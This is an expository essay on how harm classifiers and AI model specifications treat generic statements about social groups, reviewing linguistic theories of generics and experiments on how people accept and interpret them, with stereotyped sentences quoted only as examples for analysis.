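# How harm classifiers and aligned models should treat generic statements about groups

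## Generic statements, harm classifiers and model specifications

A generic statement, or generic, ascribes a property to a kind or group without specifying how many members have it. Examples are "birds fly", "ticks carry Lyme disease" and "women are nurturing". *Genericity* (Cohen, 2022) reports that every human language has generics, as far as linguists know. A generic about a social group, such as a gender, nationality, religion or occupation, is a group generic. Some group generics are useful, and others pass on stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs that a social group has some trait.

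Companies that run online platforms or build AI systems have two main tools for handling generic statements about groups. One is the harm classifier, a program that scores text against a content policy so that the company can block, flag or allow it. The other is the model specification, a developer's written account of how its AI model should behave.

### What counts as a generic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates the three forms of English generics: the bare plural ("tigers are striped"), the indefinite singular ("a tiger is striped") and the definite singular ("the tiger is striped"). The forms are not interchangeable. "A madrigal is popular" sounds odd, although "madrigals are popular" and "a madrigal is polyphonic" are both fine. The linguist John Lawler observed in 1973 that the indefinite singular works only for properties that are somehow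 essential or inherent to the kind. A generic can also state a norm. Someone who says "a woman puts family before career" is usually telling women how to live, and a survey of what women do would not refute the statement.

All of these forms can also be used for statements that are not generic. "Tigers are on the front lawn" has the same grammar as "tigers are striped", but the speaker means some particular tigers. Two tests help to separate the readings. First, if tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but "tigers are striped" does not imply "animals are striped". Second, adding "usually" barely alters "tigers are striped" but turns the lawn sentence into a different claim. The reading depends largely on the predicate. Passing states, such as being drunk or being on the lawn, tend to bring out the reading about particular individuals, while lasting properties, such as being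 tall or intelligent, tend to bring out the generic one. In content moderation, a search for plural group nouns will therefore not find generics reliably, because it will also return news reports about particular people, such as "Immigrants are waiting outside the courthouse".

A quantified statement is a generalization that includes a word or figure for how many, such as "all", "most", "some" or "30%". The standard test, from the linguist Greg Carlson, is whether the statement can answer a "how many" question. "Most tigers are striped" answers "How many tigers are striped?", but "tigers are striped" does not. A generic is also not simply a quantified statement with the quantifier left out, because the prevalence, or share of members that have the property, can be almost anything. Leslie, in *Generics*, points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though under one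 percent do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though over eighty percent are. Linguists and philosophers have not settled what makes a generic true. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) places generics on a range from "squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "pit bulls attack children", which is true of very few. Language models also distinguish generics from statements about a majority. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), twelve models agreed that most engineers are male but judged the generic version inaccurate.

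Linguists commonly represent a generic with an unspoken operator, Gen, which fills the slot where "usually" or "always" could stand. "Ravens are black" becomes

Gen *x* [Raven(*x*)] [Black(*x*)]

where the first bracket fixes what the generalization ranges over and the second gives the property. Many of them use the same operator for "Mary smokes after work", a habitual. There it ranges over occasions in Mary's life, so the sentence generalizes about one person and ascribes nothing to a group. A malicious habitual may be harassment of Mary, but it is not a claim about women or smokers. At the other extreme, "dinosaurs are extinct" describes the kind itself, since no single dinosaur can be extinct. The difficult sentences about social groups generalize over the members.

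### How a harm classifier works

A harm classifier starts from a written policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. Its staff drew up a taxonomy of unwanted content, wrote instructions for labelers, checked the quality of the labels and searched for more examples of rare kinds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the line between safe and unsafe content from thousands of labeled examples of each. If the labelers marked every politely worded stereotype as safe, the classifier will most likely do the same, even if the policy was meant to prohibit them. Changing the policy also means retraining the classifier.

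The newer type is a language model that takes the policy and the text together and produces a verdict along with its reasoning. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. A developer can test a new clause about generics by adding it to the policy and running the model again. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models, and that reasoning about every piece of content takes too much time and computing power. In some domains the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model. This could matter a good deal for generics, because a mild-sounding sentence that the small classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model, which might have classified it correctly.

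A harm classifier usually outputs a number. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, including hate and harassment, and a yes-or-no field that shows whether the text is flagged. A developer can also choose a threshold and act on any text that scores above it. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or taking action against the account.

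A false positive is acceptable text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is violating text that it misses. False positives lead to over-blocking when acted on, and false negatives lead to under-blocking. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold can separate violating text from acceptable text that the classifier scores higher. For example, if a classifier gives a demeaning generic a score of 0.35 and a sentence reporting discrimination a score of 0.40, any threshold low enough to catch the generic will also flag the report.

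Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the criterion being applied. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) write the correct label as *y*\*(*x*, π), a function of both the text *x* and the criterion π, so the same text can be safe under one criterion and unsafe under another. They gave four language models three criteria, one at a time: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author intends harm, and whether the text contains detail that could be used to do harm. The models tended to flag too much under the wording criterion, including jokes and quotations, and to miss implicit hostile intent.

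One of their results shows that a model can score well and still under-block. On a large set of online comments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 92% of the labels for harmful intent but caught only a quarter of the comments that those labels marked as violations. Violations were rare, so a model that passes nearly every comment will still match nearly all the labels. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the labels came from a fixed formula applied to another language model's scores for features of each comment, and human annotators checked only a sample of them.

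### How a specification differs

A specification applies earlier, to what the model writes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target that it can train models toward and test them against. The specification contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), makes the ban on hateful content about protected groups a hard rule, with an exception for critical or educational discussion. (A protected group shares a characteristic that a policy protects, such as race, religion, sex or disability.) OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the specification that clarified, among other things, how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, and a user's question can easily have a generic as its premise.

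Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's constitution* (2026), distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating judgment that it can apply in context. Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, that Anthropic uses the document directly in training to produce synthetic examples and rank possible responses.

In one example in the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate that excludes people of one race. In the recommended reply, the model declines to include the exclusion but writes the rest of the ad. A classifier could have flagged or passed a finished ad, but it could not have written one without the exclusion. According to OpenAI's developer guide, "The model still generates normally" when a developer requests moderation scores along with a response, and the developer then decides what to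 show. A specification could include instructions to replace a generic statement with a figure, name a cause, or narrow the subject from a whole group to the people the evidence covers.

A specification also governs only the model's own output, not what people post on a platform. The October 2025 version lets a model translate, summarize or classify offensive material that the user supplies, so a model may reproduce a sentence that it should not write itself. Models also follow their specifications imperfectly. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training lags behind revisions of the text and that a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore add classifiers as a further layer around models they have already trained to follow a specification.

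### Seven test sentences

Seven sentences, five of them generics and two quantified, make the difficulties concrete.

"Women are nurturing" is a compliment, so a program that looks for insults won't flag it. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has argued that a similar generic, "women are submissive", would suggest that the trait comes from women's nature rather than their circumstances, even if most women did defer to men. Her argument might also apply to flattering traits. But people say such things with affection every day, and most users would find a rule that blocked these statements absurd.

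"Men are violent" is an unflattering statement about a group defined by sex, a characteristic most policies protect. It is false as a claim about most men, but the speaker may be referring to a real statistical difference or describing her own experience, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording.

"Most violent offenders are men" states that difference properly, but it is easily confused with its converse, "Most men are violent offenders." Suppose a town has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 90 of its 100 violent offenders are men. Men make up 90% of the offenders, but only 0.9% of the men are offenders. The first figure bears on cue validity, which is how strongly having a property indicates that someone belongs to a group. The second is prevalence. The sentence is only about the first, but a reader may still form a belief about the second, and it is not obvious how far a writer should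 be held responsible for that belief when the sentence is accurate.

On its weakest reading, "Immigrants commit crimes" means that some immigrants do, which is true of any large population. On a stronger reading, it means that crime is typical of immigrants or sets them apart from other people. The "usually" test does not settle the meaning, because "sometimes" fits better for rare properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of mosquitoes and malaria. A speaker who is challenged can retreat to the weak reading. The October 2025 *Model Spec* lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc.", and leaves open whether immigrants as such belong on the list.

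"Some immigrants are criminals" states the weak reading explicitly and is indisputably true. But speakers seldom have a reason to say something so obvious unless they want to suggest more. A rule that exempts every statement with a quantifier would automatically allow it, while blocking it would mean treating a true statement as a violation based on a guess about the speaker's motive.

"Black Americans face discrimination in housing" has the same grammatical form as the sentence about immigrants and crime, because both link a group to something bad with a verb. But here the bad thing is done to the group by other people. Researchers, journalists and the people affected need to be able to say this, often without a percentage to cite. A classifier that flags negative words next to a racial group could easily flag this sentence, and a rule against all unquantified claims about protected groups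 would certainly forbid it.

The sentence "Autistic people avoid eye contact" might help a teacher who would otherwise take silence or a turned head for rudeness. But it doesn't indicate how many autistic people it fits, and people may doubt the diagnosis of someone who does make eye contact. Any policy that covers disability protects autistic people as a group, and the sentence could come from a clinic's leaflet, an autistic writer or a classmate making fun of someone.

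None of the seven statements contains a slur or a threat. This is a problem for the expressed-attitude test, which counts speech as hateful when it expresses hostility, contempt or disgust toward a protected group. Do rules of this kind miss generics that do harm? If so, can anyone write a rule that covers those generics and still lets people report discrimination, cite crime figures and explain a disability?

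## When people accept a generic statement as true

To check "immigrants commit crimes" against official figures, a moderator first has to know what figure would make it true. "Most immigrants commit crimes" requires more than half, but the generic statement doesn't specify a proportion. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do, while "books are paperbacks" is the standard example of a generic they reject even though the property is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another pair of examples. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs, so there must be at least as many female ducks as egg-laying ones. "Humans are right-handed" also sounds wrong, although more than ninety percent of humans are. Any cut-off low enough to make the mosquito statement true would also make the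 rejected statements true.

Most of these verdicts began as the intuitions of philosophers and linguists, and the public does not always share them. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, had Americans rate generics from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). "Books are paperbacks" averaged +0.97, which indicates mild acceptance. A theory of generics therefore has to explain both what makes a generic true and what makes people say that it is true, and the two explanations may differ.

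### Theories of what makes a generic true

One popular theory treats a generic as a universal statement with a hidden restriction. "Birds fly" means that all normal birds fly, so a bird with a broken wing is not a counterexample. This works well for defects and oddities but badly for "ducks lay eggs", because male ducks are normal too. A defender can narrow the restriction to mature females, but then "ducks are female" should also be true, since all the ducks in question are female. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, object that the theory explains little without an independent account of what "normal" means. This is a serious gap for claims about people, since a speaker can dismiss any counterexample as an abnormal member of the group.

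Cohen instead uses P(f|G), the probability that a member of group G has feature f, which is the prevalence of f in G. Cohen thinks generics have two readings. On the absolute reading, "Gs are f" is true if P(f|G) is more than one half, counting only the members that have f or some alternative to it. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of giving birth, so male ducks are not counted and "ducks lay eggs" is true. On the relative reading, the sentence is true if f is more common among Gs than among the groups they are being compared with. "Dutchmen are good sailors" can be true even if few Dutchmen are good sailors, as long as good sailors are even rarer among Frenchmen and Spaniards. The mosquito sentence is true for the same reason. Cohen links the choice of reading to intonation, with stress on "Dutchmen" suggesting the relative reading, but written posts seldom have such a cue.

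Some generics sound false even when most members of the group have the property. Most bees are sterile workers, but "bees are sexually sterile" seems wrong. To exclude such cases, Cohen requires a high probability in every relevant part of the group, and this sentence fails because queens and drones are not sterile. Leslie replied that the requirement also excludes generics that seem true. "Bees reproduce" should be false if bees are divided into queens, workers and drones, and "birds fly" should be false if birds are divided into penguins and the rest. Cohen could answer that these are not the relevant divisions, but would then need to explain why.

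Kochari and colleagues drop the idea of a threshold and make acceptability a matter of degree:

Assertability of "Gs are f" = P(f|G) − P(f|alternatives to G)

The measure is the share of a group that has a feature minus the share of a comparison group that has it. If 80% of the frogs on one island have yellow dots and none on the next island do, the value for "frogs from the first island have yellow dots" is 0.8. If 80% of the frogs on both islands have them, it is 0. The idea comes from research on learning, in which rats associated a tone with a shock only if shocks were more frequent just after the tone than at other times. The measure explains why "Germans are right-handed" sounds odd, since people of other nationalities are mostly right-handed too. When no comparison comes to mind, only prevalence counts.

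But if 1% of mosquitoes carry a virus and no other animal does, the difference in frequency is only 0.01. Van Rooij and Schulz have therefore proposed multiplying a version of this measure by the emotional impact of the feature, so that a rare danger counts for more than a rare color. A large difference isn't always enough. "Chinese speak Mandarin" sounds odd to them, although Mandarin is far more common among Chinese people than among others. They suggest that people use generics to claim a causal connection, and that among people who live in China, being Chinese makes little further difference to whether someone speaks Mandarin. The same reasoning could apply to a group with a high accident rate that happens to live where the roads are icy.

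Sarah-Jane Leslie doubts that any single statistical rule will work. In her view, generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which children use before they master words like "all" and "most". Ralston quotes her conditions in *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics*. If the property is of a characteristic type for the kind, as a way of reproducing is for an animal, only some members need to have it. If the property is striking, meaning dangerous or alarming, only some members need to have it, but the others must be disposed to have it. Otherwise, almost all members must have it. In every case, the exceptions must be negative, meaning that they lack the property without having a rival one. A male duck is a negative exception because it just doesn't lay eggs, but a hardback isn't, because it has a different binding. Leslie's conditions can therefore account for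 the duck, mosquito and paperback examples.

Ralston objects that these conditions describe how people judge generics, which need not be what makes them true. In an earlier study that he discusses, people gave "plants are ferns" an average of 0.04 on a scale from −3 (definitely false) to +3 (definitely true), but it would be strange to conclude that the sentence is neither true nor false. The philosopher Rachel Sterken goes further, arguing that rare-property generics such as the mosquito sentence are simply false and that people accept them by mistake, perhaps because they overestimate how common an alarming property is. Ratings collected by Ryu and colleagues provide some support for this. About 1% of ticks carry Lyme disease, but people rated the likelihood that a tick they encountered would carry it at 51 out of 100 on average. If Sterken is right, publishing the true figure should undermine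 the generic, whereas on Leslie's view people could learn the figure and still accept it.

*Generics in Use* (Bosse, 2021) argues that generics make a less specific claim than theorists have looked for. On this account, "nurses are caring" is true if at least one of several more specific generalizations is true, for example that most nurses are caring or that nurses ought to be caring, and the sentence does not specify which. This explains why the same words can seem true for different reasons on different occasions. But such a weak claim is very easy to satisfy. "Books are paperbacks" seems to be true on this account, although that looks like less of a problem given the +0.97 rating. Many stereotypes may be true as well. Bosse accepts this and argues that the harm of stereotypes lies in the further beliefs they produce about the group and its individual members. If that is correct, a rule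 against false generics would miss many of the harmful ones.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has a probability theory specifically of stereotypes, in which a stereotype can express any of several conditional probabilities, as long as the probability is natural. This fits "men are violent" well, because a speaker may mean the share of men who are violent or the share of violent people who are men, and may switch between them without noticing. But the word "natural" raises the same question as "normal" did. Traits that are common in a group because of a law or a housing market are hard cases, and many disputed generics describe such traits.

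### A rule fitted to people's ratings

Ryu and colleagues tried to provide the numbers a program needs by measuring which generics people accept. They recruited 456 people in the United States and used 84 generics. One group rated how acceptable each sentence was, and a separate group rated either prevalence or cue validity. For prevalence, people imagined meeting a duck, for example, and rated how likely it was to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. For cue validity, they imagined a bird that lays eggs and rated how likely it was to be a duck, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). The prevalence figure therefore measures what people expect, which may be far from the truth, as with the ticks.

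Twenty of the sentences placed one kind inside another, as in "dogs are mammals", and for these prevalence alone predicted acceptance well. For the other 64, which ascribed a feature to a kind, both factors mattered:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability (−3 to +3), P is expected prevalence (0 to 100), and C is cue validity (−3 to +3). The last term means that prevalence matters less as the property becomes more distinctive.

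The Velmians are an invented nationality. Suppose people think there is a 25% chance that a Velmian plays the nose harp, and that anyone who plays it is probably Velmian, so C is 2. Then A = −1.81 + 1.00 + 2.32 − 0.50 = 1.01. Now suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a Velmian drinks tea. People everywhere drink tea, so a tea drinker is unlikely to be Velmian, and C is −1. Then A = −1.81 + 2.40 − 1.16 + 0.60 = 0.03. People should lean toward accepting "Velmians play the nose harp" and be undecided about "Velmians drink tea", even though they think a Velmian is more than twice as likely to drink tea as to play the nose harp.

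The cut-off between accepting and rejecting a generic is the expected prevalence at which A is zero. It varies with the property, from about 59 when C is −1 to about 45 when C is 0 and about 22 when C is 1.

The formula only roughly predicts people's ratings, even for the sentences it was fitted to. The table compares those ratings with the formula's predictions, calculated from the published coefficients.

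| Generic | Expected prevalence | Cue validity | Formula | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | 51 | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.26 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.91 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.29 | 0.95 | −0.87 |
| Engineers are male | 69 | 0.38 | 1.14 | −1.29 |

The last two rows are worrying for anyone who wants to moderate claims about groups. They are two of the four sentences that had an expected prevalence above 60 but still got a negative rating. All four were about people, and the other two were "teachers are female" and "humans are over 3 years old". The researchers suggest that people find it easier to think of exceptions among humans, or that they are reluctant to endorse anything that sounds like a stereotype. If reluctance is the reason, the ratings may reflect what people are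 willing to say in a survey more than what they believe.

The formula also calls for caution because it is based on only 64 sentences, few of them about social groups. None had an expected prevalence below 21, so the formula is untested for properties that people know to be rare. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* got the same coefficients from the published ratings and found that language models combine prevalence and cue validity in much the same way as people do. It also reports that these two factors explain only 55% of the variation in people's ratings.

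Cue validity also depends on the comparison. Few things that wear dresses are dolls, but a toy that wears a dress probably is one. Naming toys as the comparison raised the rating for dolls from 0.47 in an earlier study to 2.00. Similarly, the result for "Immigrants commit crimes" could be quite different depending on whether immigrants are compared with the whole native-born population or with native-born people of the same age and income, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which comparison is meant.

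### Does danger lower the bar?

Leslie's theory implies that people need less evidence to accept a generic about a dangerous property, and a 2010 experiment by the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues appeared to confirm this. They told people what percentage of lorches, an invented animal, had a certain feature, then asked whether the generic was true. At the same prevalence, people were more likely to accept "lorches have dangerous purple feathers" than "lorches have purple feathers". If people do need less evidence for such generics, then statements that link a group with violence or disease will spread more easily than statements about its food or music.

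Later work has made the effect look smaller. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three preregistered experiments. In the first, 329 people looked at pictures of animals from two islands, with a feature marked on 12% to 92% of them, and rated generics about harmless features, such as dark blue wings, and dangerous ones, such as being highly aggressive. Danger raised the ratings only as much as an extra three or four percentage points of prevalence would have. To check whether people had ignored the danger and just counted the marks, the researchers gave 289 people in the second experiment written percentages and vivid details, such as a beetle sting that causes the skin to turn black and die. The effect was about the same size.

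The third experiment asked 321 people to answer "true" or "false". Danger now increased acceptance by as much as a rise of almost ten points in prevalence would, but most people still did not accept generics about rare dangerous properties. The researchers' theory had predicted a larger effect, and they acknowledge that the result does not fully explain the mosquito sentence. They also tested some textbook examples on 199 people. Everyone accepted "birds fly" and "dogs bark", but acceptance of five generics about rare dangers, such as "sharks attack bathers", ranged from 47% to 96%. At least some of the examples that motivated the theory are less widely accepted than the literature assumed.

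None of these experiments used human groups. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) included them in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, which reports four studies with 665 participants. Mirabile and colleagues re-examined one of these studies, in which the original analysis had found no significant effect of danger on whether people judged a generic true. They noticed that the original researchers had excluded some participants partly because their answers did show such an effect, and they considered this a questionable reason for exclusion. With everyone included, danger had the same effect as a rise in prevalence of four to five percentage points. So danger probably has a modest effect.

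The most demanding test so far is a registered report, a study whose design reviewers approve before the researchers collect the data. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed Belgian psychology students figures for pairs of invented alien groups and asked them to rate how justifiable a generic about one group was, from −3 to +3. They separately varied whether the feature was dangerous, whether about 25%, 50% or 75% of the group had it, and whether it was about 20 percentage points more common, equally common or 20 points less common in the other group. Earlier studies had often not separated these factors. For example, a virus that mosquitoes carry is both dangerous and rare in other animals.

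Prevalence had the largest effect on ratings. Among the 175 students in the main analysis, the average rating was 1.40 when 75% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at 50% and −1.31 at 25%. The comparison with the other group had a much smaller effect, moving the average only from −0.15 to 0.11. Danger made a detectable difference only at the 50% level, where dangerous features averaged −0.09 and harmless ones −0.23. But the interaction between danger and prevalence fell just short of significance when the researchers left out 28 students who had guessed part of the study's purpose. Prevalence alone accounted for 66% of the variation in ratings, while none of the four comparative formulas the researchers tested, including one from van Rooij and Schulz, accounted for more than 7%.

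This is strong evidence against a large danger effect in the laboratory, but it does not fairly test the mosquito sentence. No feature was rarer than about 25%, and the gap between groups was never much more than 20 points. The students also saw every combination, which may have encouraged them to compare the figures and pay less attention to the features themselves. The features belonged to imaginary aliens, which people have little reason to fear. Hermans and colleagues favor a mixed theory, in which people weigh the statistics against a standard that shifts with the context.

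Distinctiveness is more likely than danger to matter for generics about social groups, although its effect depends on how people learn about the groups. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, point out that Cimpian's team had tested distinctiveness with longer descriptions and put the word "distinctive" in the generic, which could have made the feature seem more important. The word "dangerous" in the lorch sentence could have had a similar effect. In Rothermund and Deutsch's three experiments, with 219, 248 and 249 participants, people met eight members of one invented kind and then eight of another, one at a time. Some traits were shared by both kinds, and others were distinctive to one. People were more likely to accept a generic about a distinctive trait than about a shared one, but only for the kind they met second. For the kind they met first, distinctiveness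 made no significant difference in the first experiment and reduced acceptance in the other two, most clearly in the third.

To explain the result, Rothermund and Deutsch propose that people learn about the first group without anything to compare it with, and then notice how the second group differs. They add that people usually learn about minorities and outsiders second. If the result carries over to real groups, people will form generics more easily about a minority's distinctive traits than about the majority's, even when the figures are the same.

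The wording of the question also matters. Mirabile and colleagues estimated from their true-or-false experiment that about 98% of people would accept a harmless generic when half the group has the trait, while students in Hermans and colleagues' study found generics at that prevalence slightly unjustifiable. In Rothermund and Deutsch's first two experiments, more than 60% of people accepted generics about traits that only a quarter of the group had. The materials differed in many ways, so the wording may not fully explain these results. Still, people seem to call a generic true on evidence they would not consider a good reason for asserting it.

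### Fact-checking and retreat

An automated fact-checker that marks a generic as false whenever less than 50% of the group has the trait would reject some generics that people accept and need. For example, if 4% of Velmians carry the gene for a serious blood disorder and almost nobody else does, then "Velmians carry the gene" is useful to a doctor and reasonable by most of the theories above, but the fact-checker would label it misinformation.

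A classifier that judges generics by prevalence will also approve some that people reject. "Engineers are male" would pass easily wherever most engineers are men, although it had one of the lowest ratings of any sentence in Ryu and colleagues' study. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because lowering it enough to accept the gene sentence lets in more sentences like the one about engineers. Prevalence may also not be what the speaker meant. Someone who says "men are violent" because most violent offenders are men will not feel refuted by hearing that only a small share of men offend.

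A speaker may stand by a generic statement even after hearing real exceptions to it. Bosse became interested in generics after a family argument in which her brother, who worked in a shop, said that women would buy anything if someone complimented their hair. When she named several women who would not, he replied that her examples were compatible with his claim, and she could not tell what would count against it. The Polish study *Generics and Context* similarly found, under controlled conditions, that acceptance of plural generics stayed about the same when the surrounding text drew attention to exceptions.

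A speaker who says that immigrants commit crimes can use this flexibility deliberately. If someone shows him that very few immigrants have a criminal record, he can reply that he only meant they offend more than other people. If he then learns that they don't offend more, he can say he only meant that some immigrants commit crimes, which nobody can deny. His claim gets weaker each time, but he never has to withdraw the original sentence and can keep repeating it.

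Whether this is dishonest depends partly on which theory is right. If a generic is a claim about the majority, the speaker has abandoned his claim while pretending to explain it. On Cohen's account, he may have moved from one legitimate reading to another. On Bosse's, the words literally expressed only the weak claim, and the audience was led to supply any stronger one. She regards generics as a kind of hedging that lets people share what they have noticed before they have the evidence for a precise claim. A teacher who says that new pupils are shy may be doing this, and may sincerely retreat to "well, the ones I've taught" when a colleague disagrees.

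A moderator usually sees only a speaker's first statement, before anyone has challenged it, and so cannot use the speaker's response to a challenge to tell a teacher from a propagandist. Judging every generic by its weakest reading, that some members of the group fit it, would clear almost all of them, because almost any behavior occurs in some members of a large group. Under the strongest reading, that every member fits it, one autistic person who makes eye contact would be enough to condemn "autistic people avoid eye contact."

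## What listeners conclude from a generic, and what a denial leaves in place

A reader who sees "immigrants commit crimes" in a feed knows no more than the moderator about which meaning the speaker intended. Experiments with invented groups suggest that readers tend to conclude that nearly everyone in the group has the trait, even though people accept generics as true on much weaker evidence.

### Accepted for some, understood as nearly all

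The 2010 paper by Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman, which tested whether danger makes generics easier to accept, was mainly about this mismatch. In its first study, some participants read a generic such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others learned the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged the generic true or false. According to Cella and colleagues, the estimates averaged about 95%, and the percentages at which people answered "true" averaged about 70%.

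The researchers got the 70% by averaging all the prevalence levels at which each participant answered "true", so it isn't the lowest prevalence that people accept. Someone who accepted the generic at 50%, 70% and 90% scored 70, and someone who accepted it at every level, including 10%, scored 50. A participant who accepted any of the generics could score at most 90, while the estimates could go up to 100, so the scoring itself might produce a gap. But the researchers also tested sentences that began with "most", scored the same way, and for these the two tasks gave equivalent averages. The scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap with generics.

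Cella and colleagues repeated the animal study with 112 American adults, added a 100% level, and again found a large gap, almost two standard deviations. They then had 213 adults read about either animals or groups of people on a remote island. The traits included having large tonsils and sleeping under trees. The gap was about as large for people as for animals.

This result could have been different, because people expect human groups to be more varied than animal groups. In a supplementary study, participants who learned that three members of a group had a trait said they would generalize it less widely for people than for animals. Hearing a generic seems to have removed that caution about people.

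People may also accept generics about human groups on slightly less evidence than other generics. In a third study, with 229 adults, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a generic about people than other generics when prevalence was 10%, but 9 to 13 points less likely when it was 70% or higher. The second study had found a similar but weaker pattern. In the fourth, people accepted generics about human groups more readily overall, and the effect did not reverse at high prevalence. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to differences in the sentences, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 17-point difference.

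The third study also compared harmless traits with dangerous ones, such as hunting strangers or carrying a deadly virus. Participants gave lower estimates for the dangerous traits. Cella and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people have learned from sentences about sharks and mosquitoes that speakers make claims about danger on the basis of a few cases. Participants may instead have been reluctant to call nearly all members of a group dangerous, but their estimates were unrelated to their scores on a questionnaire that measures how much people try to look good. The result is mildly reassuring about generics that link a group with crime, but a moderate overestimate of how many Velmians hunt strangers could do much more harm than a large overestimate of how many sleep under trees.

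Cimpian's team found that the gap shrinks for traits that sound accidental or temporary, as in "lorches have muddy feathers". Similarly, readers might take "Velmians are out of work" as a remark about this year if they know that a factory has just closed, and otherwise as a remark about what Velmians are like.

This makes it a bigger problem when the speaker falls back on "I only meant some," because many readers will already have drawn the stronger conclusion and won't see the clarification.

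### A listener who has to guess the threshold

Readers could overshoot in this way without any special tendency to stereotype, as Tessler and Goodman argue in *The Language of Generalization* (2016). They treat a generic as a claim about prevalence with the number missing. "Most Velmians bathe at dawn" is true if the prevalence is above 50%. "Velmians bathe at dawn" is true if the prevalence is above some threshold θ, but the sentence leaves θ open, much as "tall" leaves open how tall. The listener therefore has to guess the prevalence *p* and the threshold together:

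L(*p*, θ | generic) ∝ [*p* > θ] × P(θ) × P(*p*)

P(*p*) is what the listener believed about the prevalence before hearing the sentence. Under P(θ), every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bracket is 1 if *p* is above θ and 0 otherwise, and the sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

If all thresholds are equally likely, the chance that θ falls below *p* is *p*. For example, a prevalence of 0.9 exceeds nine tenths of the possible thresholds. We can therefore find the listener's new beliefs by multiplying the old belief in each prevalence by that prevalence and rescaling.

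Suppose a listener knows nothing about Velmians and considers only four possible prevalences. Bathing at dawn is a custom, and customs are often widespread among the peoples that have them. A deadly virus is absent from most peoples, and where it occurs, few people carry it. The table shows how likely the listener thinks each prevalence is before and after hearing "Velmians bathe at dawn" or "Velmians carry a deadly virus".

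| Share of Velmians with the trait | Custom, before | Custom, after | Virus, before | Virus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Average expected share | 24% | 78% | 6% | 32% |

For the virus at 10%, the product is 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. Dividing this by 0.06, the sum of the four products in that column, gives 0.60. The listener now expects about a third of Velmians to carry the virus and more than three quarters to bathe at dawn.

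The speaker in this model knows the real prevalence and either says the generic or stays silent, depending on which would give the listener a better idea of it. In the simplest version, the probability of speaking is the listener's "after" belief in the real prevalence divided by the sum of the "before" and "after" beliefs. If 10% of Velmians carry the virus, this probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.36), or about 0.63. If 10% of Velmians bathe at dawn, the probability is only about 0.29, because the generic would make the listener think the custom was nearly universal.

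Under this rule, the speaker is more likely than not to utter the generic if the real prevalence is higher than the listener previously expected, which was 6% for the virus and 24% for the custom. So a cooperative speaker can call the virus sentence true at 10%, and a sensible listener can then estimate the prevalence at 32%, without either being prejudiced or dishonest.

How far listeners overshoot depends on what they expected beforehand. A listener who initially considers every prevalence equally likely ends up with an average estimate of two thirds, well short of the 95% in Cimpian's experiment. Listeners get near 95% only if they start out thinking that either nearly all members of a kind have the trait or nearly none do. That expectation is reasonable for the color of a bird's feathers but less reasonable for people. Someone who assumes that the members of a foreign group are all alike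 will draw a stronger conclusion from the same sentence.

Tessler and Goodman report that the model closely fitted people's judgments of generics, habituals and causal statements, and that simpler models did not fit as well. The lower estimates for dangerous traits also support the model, because people expect such traits to be rare. Van Rooij and Schulz's theory had implied that alarming traits would seem more widespread. It is harder for the model to explain why generics led to similar estimates for animals and people, even though participants expected less uniformity among people. Cella and colleagues had noted in advance that such a result would mean the model needed updating. But the objection isn't decisive, because their supplementary study asked only how widely people would extend a trait, and the model depends on the whole spread of expectations.

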